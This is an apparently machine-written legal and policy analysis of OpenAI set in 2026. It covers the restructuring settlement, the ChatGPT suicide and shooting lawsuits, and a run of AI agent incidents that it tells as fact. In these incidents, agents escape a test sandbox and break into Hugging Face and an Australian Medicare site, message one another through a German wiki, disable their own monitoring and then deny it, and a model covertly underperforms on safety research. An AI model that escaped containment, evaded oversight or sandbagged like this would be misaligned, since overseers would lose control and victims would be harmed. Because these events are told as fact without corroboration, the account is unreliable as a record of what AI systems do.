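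The attorneys general might not hear of the flaw at all. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. Bonta could ask about security flaws at these meetings. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission", but the memorandum does not clearly require it to report a flaw without being asked. The Foundation's duties to give notice of specific events do not cover a dangerous model. It must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a cut in its own rights or a move out of California, and it must announce material changes to the SSC's authority.

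The PBC must also publish a report at least once a year to "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". OpenAI could meet this requirement without mentioning the passwords. Outside assessors might discover them, because OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and monitoring systems from inside the company. The memorandum does not require these assessments.

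If the PBC's directors broke the mission-only rule, California could take OpenAI to the San Francisco Superior Court, which handles disputes under the memorandum. Delaware's attorney general could also sue, and the Foundation could dismiss the PBC's directors. The attorneys general of both states can also act against Foundation directors who neglect the charity's purpose. Customers whose passwords leaked could claim for their own losses, but the memorandum does not let them or the researchers enforce the rule, and it sets no fine for a breach.

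### How much the settlement constrains OpenAI

*The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain, saw two "silver linings" in the deal: the mission-only rule and the SSC's power to halt releases. An ordinary PBC board could study the password flaw, weigh the lost revenue and lawfully decide to keep selling. OpenAI's directors cannot use lost revenue as a reason, and the two attorneys general can challenge them if they do. The attorneys general can now enforce specific promises as well as the general duties of a charity's directors.

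The committee has also used its power. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more data had held up releases on many other occasions, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. This is the best evidence that the SSC is more than a formality, but the public record doesn't explain when or why it requested the two delays, which could have averted a serious danger or only allowed another week of routine tests.

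The committee may have too few resources to oversee the PBC. Its members are part-time directors, and the company has thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money. Taylor testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit has the power to stop the PBC from releasing a model.

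Not For Private Gain published this assessment in September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment. It graded OpenAI on 20 commitments:

| Grade | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

"Presumed compliant" mostly meant that the campaign had seen no sign of a breach. For instance, it could not tell whether the meetings with the attorneys general had taken place. The large number of commitments in this group shows how little an outsider can verify.

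The three potential breaches concerned the mission-only rule, the Foundation's resources and the independence of the PBC's directors. The campaign said that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Besides Altman, five of the six also sat on the PBC board. The campaign's case on the mission-only rule relied largely on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had seen warning signs but continued its tests. This is evidence of bad safety decisions, but the rule governs what directors consider, and the public does not know whether the directors or the SSC heard about the warnings in time.

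The Foundation met one of the campaign's demands by appointing Christiano. In its announcement, it credited the attorneys general with strengthening OpenAI's governance but did not address the assessment. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company issued a year after the deal, said the appointment met only the bare minimum. It also faulted OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement. The wording matters more under the new rule, because directors may now consider only the mission.

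In November 2026 Bonta turned to other laws, suing the Foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face incident and similar ones. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which do not require him to prove what the directors were thinking. It alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, the state did not get the information it needed, despite the memorandum's promise of timely information. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face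 hack*).

### The planned stock market listing

On the day OpenAI completed the restructuring, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The company filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026 (Associated Press, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). Its finance chief told employees in August that it would be public in 2027 or sooner.

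Critics wanted the state to act first. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition of California nonprofits asked Bonta in May to order an independent valuation of the Foundation's assets and to examine whether its board was independent enough. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's right to appoint directors and the SSC's contract would remain in force after the listing. As of September, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the PBC's certificate and no event that would have required notice to the attorneys general.

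A listing could go ahead without changing any of these rights. OpenAI would generally need the Foundation's written approval to give new investors a vote on directors, and cutting the Foundation's own power to appoint directors would require 21 days' notice to Bonta. He could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to study the change, but the memorandum gives him no veto, so he would have to persuade a court to stop it. The Foundation's board can also give up the Foundation's controlling shares altogether, and nine of the board's 11 members are directors of the company that would go public.

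## OpenAI's data on distressed users and the lawsuits over ChatGPT

While OpenAI was negotiating its restructuring, families of ChatGPT users began suing it over deaths. OpenAI had studied how ChatGPT affected people, as Meta had with its apps, and it also kept records of users' conversations with it. Plaintiffs use both the studies and the records to argue that the company knew about the danger.

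### What OpenAI could measure

OpenAI runs classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a message is to involve self-harm, violence or another listed danger. The company flags messages that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer people in trouble but flags more harmless messages. According to OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was.

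In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also published two studies of whether people become dependent on ChatGPT. In the first, researchers used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional content and surveyed about 4,000 users. In the second, they randomly assigned 981 people to use text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT over four weeks. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less contact with other people. But participants chose how long to spend, so the lonelier ones may have used it more.

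OpenAI published these results before any family had sued it over a death.

### The update withdrawn in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, including decisions to stop taking medication. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained on 2 May that it trains models by rewarding answers that score well on several signals. For this update, it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the one that limited sycophancy.

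Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics and coding, its handling of dangerous requests and its general helpfulness. It also gave the update to a small group of ordinary users, who seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said the updated model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI trusted the other results and released it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

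The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that people who tried the update were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day, and that this outweighed the objections of the team responsible for the chatbot's behaviour. It also reported that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had written in August that it did not measure success by time spent. Daily users and time spent are different measures, but a chatbot that people find hard to stop using could increase both.

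OpenAI's 2 May account was unusually frank, and it gave future plaintiffs a written admission that the company had released a model despite its testers' doubts. But users had already posted examples of the model's sycophancy online, so staying silent would not have hidden the problem. OpenAI also said in the post that it would treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release, which is useful evidence for a company accused of ignoring a danger.

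### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update. His parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they sued OpenAI and Altman in August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They blame the version of GPT-4o that preceded the update, so the fact that OpenAI withdrew the update does not by itself help their case.

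The Raines rely heavily on OpenAI's flags. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, the company's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The family alleges that ChatGPT nevertheless continued the conversations and that OpenAI started no emergency procedure. It also alleges that the company automatically blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for self-harm. If true, that would help show that a safer design was practical.

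A flag does not prove that any employee read the message, and 196 of the 377 flagged messages scored 50% or less. The rise over four months is stronger evidence than any single score. OpenAI wrote on the day of the lawsuit that it was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond properly when someone expressed suicidal intent in one conversation and later started another. The Raines filed before discovery, so OpenAI's internal records may change the count.

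In October 2025 the family amended the complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct. They alleged that, before Adam's death, the company had weakened its rules by telling its models to continue conversations about self-harm instead of refusing them. Proof of that would support punitive damages.

OpenAI answered in November that the death was "a tragedy" but that ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Carrier Management (2025), the company's lawyers said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. They also argued that he had broken the terms of use and deliberately worked around the safeguards, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns about its flattery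 and safety.

ChatGPT's referrals help OpenAI argue that it took care. They also help the Raines, because they mean that ChatGPT responded to signs of danger more than 100 times. To decide causation, the jury would still have to determine whether the Raines' son would have died without the chatbot.

No jury has heard the case. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped it with similar suits so they could share discovery. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12. By July there were about two dozen, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according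 to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

### The estimates of October 2025

Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The percentages below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, the figure in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

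| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people showed more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them twice.

OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, having outside clinicians review its definitions, and searching real conversations for matches. Rare conditions are hard to count this way. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a condition and a classifier is right 99% of the time. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 people who have the condition and wrongly flag about 10,000 who don't, so only about 1% of the flags would be correct.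 OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms and that its estimates might "change materially", but it did not publish an error rate for them.

The figures describe what users wrote, not medical diagnoses, and do not show how ChatGPT affected them. About one in twenty American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with 800 million users will reach many such people. Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, complained in the *New York Times* that the company had given no earlier figures, which outsiders could have used to check whether the numbers rose after the April update.

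OpenAI published the estimates alongside test results that suggested it was fixing the problem. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide, a new version of its GPT-5 model gave acceptable replies 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. On conversations involving delusions, psychosis or mania, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI designed and scored these tests itself. Clinicians also compared the new model's replies with GPT-4o's and found 39% to 52% fewer bad ones, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

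A plaintiff harmed by the previous version could quote the 27% result. OpenAI would reply, as it does in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, that it built the test from cases its models were already handling poorly, so the result does not reflect ordinary use. Jurors might find that distinction hard to follow.

The estimates also make it difficult for OpenAI to argue that any injury after October 2025 was unforeseeable. They are weaker evidence that Adam Raine's death, six months earlier, was foreseeable, but his parents' lawyers can use discovery to ask when the company began making such estimates and what it first found.

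Publishing its data also helps OpenAI resist punitive damages, because it is harder to accuse a company of knowingly ignoring a danger if it measured the danger, consulted clinicians and changed its model. OpenAI can show that it told the public what it had found, unlike Meta with its Facebook deactivation study. In lawsuits over later injuries, much will depend on whether the changes worked as well for real users as they did in OpenAI's tests.

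### Later lawsuits

Some of the later suits concern violence against other people. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His mother's estate has also sued. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit go ahead alongside the state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge ruled on the overlap between the suits, not on whether OpenAI was at fault.

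The same month, a woman sued because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. A California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The judge was responding to an emergency, so the order does little to clarify what OpenAI must do when it detects a danger on its own.

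By September, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to consumers, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In October, eight state attorneys general joined Florida's in suing the company. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). As in New Mexico's case against Meta, the states can compare such claims with what OpenAI's researchers and monitoring systems had found.

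### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Two of the victims were members of her family, and the others were five students and an educational assistant at a school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account after she described scenarios involving gun violence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI staff had debated alerting the police and decided not to. After the ban, she opened a second account.

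Survivors, victims' families and the province of British Columbia have sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police but that Altman and other leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). This allegation depends on whistleblowers who spoke to the newspaper. OpenAI says its reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that it required before going to the police (EconoTimes, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). All this happened before OpenAI's directors were required to consider only the mission on safety matters, and the public does not know whether the board heard about the account.

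Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. OpenAI told Canada's government in February that it had changed its criteria and would now report the same account.

In a motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits that became public on 7 December, OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn anyone. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company said it did not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that OpenAI had filed the motion several weeks earlier.

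US law generally does not require people to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The California Supreme Court made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), after a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman and then did so. The court held that therapists who recognise such a danger must take reasonable steps to protect the victim. The exception depends on the special relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI can point out that the shooter was never its patient and that no public evidence shows she had named a target by June 2025.

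Another exception covers people who take on the task of protecting others and do it carelessly. Plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI took on this task when it scanned conversations for violence and had staff review the results. The company could answer that this exception usually applies only if the carelessness increased the danger or someone relied on the protection. A ban probably did not make the shooter more dangerous, and nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew that OpenAI was monitoring conversations.

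A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because OpenAI had found the shooter's account and discussed it. If the court decides that detection creates a duty to act, AI companies will have a reason to report more users to the police, but also a reason to monitor fewer conversations. If it decides that there is no duty, they can keep monitoring without that legal risk and will still choose whether to warn anyone.

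A duty to report every flagged account would be a poor solution, because most people who write about violence never commit any, and unnecessary police visits can endanger someone in a mental health crisis. A narrower duty would cover only accounts that trained reviewers judged to be a serious threat. Under that rule, the plaintiffs' case would depend on what OpenAI's reviewers concluded in June 2025, which discovery could establish.

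OpenAI also defends ChatGPT's behavior, saying that the chatbot refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that the plaintiffs have quoted the conversations selectively. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its safeguards. As in *Raine*, the refusals support OpenAI's claim that its safeguards worked, but they also suggest how much warning the company had.

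OpenAI fought to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed while using them in its defence. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a blanket seal on 3 December. OpenAI had cited a police investigation and privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and British Columbia opposed it. The judge allowed narrow redactions, including for advice on making weapons. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

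### Whether courts will admit the data

No court is known to have decided whether jurors may see OpenAI's message flags or its estimates of how many users are in distress, or how much either would prove. Judges have so far ruled mainly on access to conversations. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law restricting the disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. In a copyright case brought by newspapers, another judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Plaintiffs in the injury cases would need data on other users to show a pattern, and they could cite that order when they ask for it.

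OpenAI may try to exclude evidence of its later improvements. US courts generally do not let a plaintiff prove negligence by showing that the defendant made its product safer after the injury, because admitting such evidence would discourage repairs. In federal court, this rule also covers claims that a product was defective. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict liability, which is one of the Raines' claims. The Raines' jury might therefore hear about the improvements to GPT-5, while a federal jury in the Tumbler Ridge cases might not hear about the new criteria for calling the police. Many courts have also refused to extend the rule to a company's own study of what went wrong. A jury could therefore hear OpenAI's estimate that 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning,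 even if the judge excluded evidence of the changes that the company announced with it.

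## OpenAI's 2026 reports of misbehaving AI agents

Besides the lawsuits over what ChatGPT told its users, OpenAI had to answer in 2026 to organisations whose computers its AI agents had entered. An agent is a model that can operate a computer and work through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Developers call it a misalignment incident when an AI system acts against their intentions.

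OpenAI's records of these incidents were safety findings, and disclosing them carried a legal risk. The company sometimes knew what its agents had done before the victim did, and warning the victim would also identify OpenAI as a party the victim could sue.

### When OpenAI knew and whom it told

Three incidents drew most of the attention:

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When it told the victim | When the public learned of OpenAI's role |
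|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | May and June | Reportedly weeks before the public | No public date | 4 September |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Hugging Face | Weekend of 11 July | 19 to 20 July | Reportedly ten days after the break-in | 21 July |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, suffered the most serious breach. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model that it used only internally. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals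 could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

One of OpenAI's teams had seen in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI conceded in August that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

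James (2026) reports the ten-day delay in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. By OpenAI's account, its staff did not know about the break-in for most of that time. They noticed suspicious activity inside the company on 19 July, stopped the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) also reports that employees were unaware for several days. The delay is therefore better evidence of slow detection than of reluctance to disclose. But OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the break-in, because Hugging Face had already announced it.

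The German wiki incident did much less damage, but OpenAI kept quiet about it for longer. Its agents used a dormant programming wiki to leave messages for one another. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts more than 15,000 edits, which nobody outside the company noticed until late August. Independent researchers published their findings on 4 September, and Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) added information from two people familiar with the matter.

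OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. It said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing such incidents and promised a framework within weeks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks, but Fortune later reported that they had known for months.

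The Medicare breach is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved some non-public data (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

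OpenAI's security team searched back through billions of test and training runs and had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later, at an address meant for tips from the public. It wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

The government was slow too. Services Australia's staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach only after nine days. Officials worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, revealed the breach in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that Albanese also complained to Altman about the late disclosure, and that the agents might have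 compromised three other government systems.

According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI then announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity". One alert concerned a second incident involving the Australian government. The total does not show how many of these organisations suffered damage.

### The reporting process

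OpenAI published the promised framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September. According to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026), the framework defines misalignment broadly, as a failure to follow human values and safety goals. A case can therefore qualify even if nobody outside the company was hurt.

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how the process works. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks:

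| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no stated number of days |

An employee who thinks the reviewers are wrong to withhold a case can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but it can delay the details for security or legal reasons, or to give an affected organisation time to fix a weakness. It says it leans towards publishing when a case's importance is uncertain. Its own staff and executives currently decide which cases to publish, but it says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

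Even if OpenAI's publication targets had applied, they would probably have set no fixed deadline for the three well-known incidents, which caused the most trouble. All three involved outside organisations, and OpenAI generally puts complex cases of that kind on the slowest track. If the Medicare case had been on one of the two faster tracks, counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publish by 20 August or 28 August, well before it told Services Australia.

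Telling the victim first and the public later is justified because a weakness needs to be repaired before it is announced. That is no reason to delay warning the victim, and the targets that Fried and Sabin describe apply only to publication.

OpenAI published six cases with the framework, all involving unreleased models or training runs. In one, a model wrote notes to itself that included instructions to ignore its developers' messages. In another, a model that could not find a company's earnings figures invented them. OpenAI reported uploads in which models put data on public websites without asking the user. Two of these happened in October 2025 and January 2026, so the public learned of the earlier one about 11 months later.

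OpenAI also wrote that the AI industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The company had a commercial reason to leave that statement out, because it earns money from increasingly powerful models.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

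### The finding about safety research

In November OpenAI disclosed that its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra, a model it had already released, abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with some safety research. To test this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and described the work as either safety research or research on making models more capable.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version of the tasks and about 16% in the other version, without admitting that it was doing worse work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no such gap. GPT-6 Astra's drop was associated with ethical doubts it expressed about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of the tasks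 would arguably have been right. Its monitors mostly missed the underperformance, and the company could not find the exact cause.

This disclosure was a greater commercial risk than Google's account of its mistaken training run, because Google's result came from a model that was not for sale. GPT-6 Astra's customers might reasonably ask whether the model also does worse work for them without disclosing it. The finding does not show that it does, and a customer who sued would have to prove a loss, so the commercial risk of publishing was probably larger than the legal risk. OpenAI also had a safety reason to publish, since other developers rely on their own models for the same kind of research.

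### The dismissals and David Robinson's resignation

Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, saying they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". According to news reports, they had allegedly given confidential information, some of it about the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, to an outside AI safety organisation. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers have said publicly exactly what was shared.

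The researchers dispute the accusation and say they dealt with outsiders only as part of their jobs. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three advocates for AI whistleblowers, gives more of their side. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak said he had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

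OpenAI had a plausible security reason to protect information about its infrastructure, because an attacker could use it. Its policy on raising concerns also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as a violation that staff should report. But the main dispute is over what the company had authorised, and an employee whose job includes helping an outside investigator has to share some information. The dismissals looked worse because OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord two days earlier that committed AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

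Representative Greg Casar said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, replied that California's whistleblower protection covers reports to the government or within a company, but not to private groups. He did not take a position on whether the dismissals were fair. A version of the company's policy (OpenAI, 2024) permits staff to take concerns to government agencies.

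Even if the researchers broke the rules, their dismissals may discourage other employees from disclosing incidents. OpenAI's new process relies on employees to flag incidents and to appeal when reviewers want to withhold one. If senior leadership rejects the appeal, the employee now has reason to fear dismissal for telling an outside safety group. There is no public evidence that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for trying to reveal an incident it had hidden.

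David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson was well placed to see how the company turned safety findings into published text, but his general criticism of its culture does not show that it removed a particular finding.

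### The two training pauses

OpenAI had recently slowed down twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Altman said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI kept a larger training run for a future model on hold for longer.

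The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI ordered the pause after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since removed live internet access from its most advanced training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

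These pauses are some of the better evidence that OpenAI gave up progress for safety, since delaying training can also delay the products that fund it. But both pauses were short, and continuing to train would have carried legal risks. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would have struggled to convince a court that a model's escape onto the internet was unforeseeable. A similar break-in during September would have given a plaintiff a much stronger argument for punitive damages.

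### The investigations

The US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agency asked about security incidents and safeguards, and requested marketing materials and documents on privacy policies. It also planned to make senior executives testify.

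Hugging Face and Services Australia were not harmed as consumers of OpenAI's products, so the agency may instead compare OpenAI's marketing with what the company's staff knew, as New Mexico did with Meta.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the same two companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and entered other systems. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

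The Act may be hard to apply to these incidents. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers this kind of testing, and Constantin notes that the reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work at Hugging Face. OpenAI has also signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly either. A developer could therefore have to tell regulators less about its most capable model than about the weaker ones it sells.

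In California, Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in the same week that it announced the 100 alerts, and sued in November. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) connects the company's growing legal risk to the incidents and to the number of organisations it had alerted.

### Liability for the breach, the delay and the admissions

The organisations whose systems OpenAI's agents entered could sue over the breach. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. But its provisions on breaking into computers require intentional access, and OpenAI says no human directed the agents to break in. Courts have not yet settled whether a developer counts as intending the access its agent gains while pursuing a goal.

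Negligence does not require intent, so Hugging Face could argue that a careful company would have stopped the test after the alert of 27 June. But a US rule often prevents plaintiffs from recovering purely financial losses in negligence, so an organisation that paid experts to check its servers might get nothing if the agents had not damaged any property.

This liability exists whether or not OpenAI discloses the breach. Disclosure makes enforcement more likely, because a victim cannot sue an intruder it has not identified. But OpenAI cannot rely on silence to outlast the claim, because the two-year deadline for suing under the Act can start when the victim discovers the damage.

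A claim for late notice depends on what harm the delay caused. US law often requires people whose conduct has endangered others to take reasonable steps to limit the harm, even if they were not at fault. This gives the victims of OpenAI's agents a stronger claim to a warning than the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have, because the danger in that case came from a customer. But the weakness in the Medicare website existed before the agent found it, so OpenAI could argue that it did not create all of the risk.

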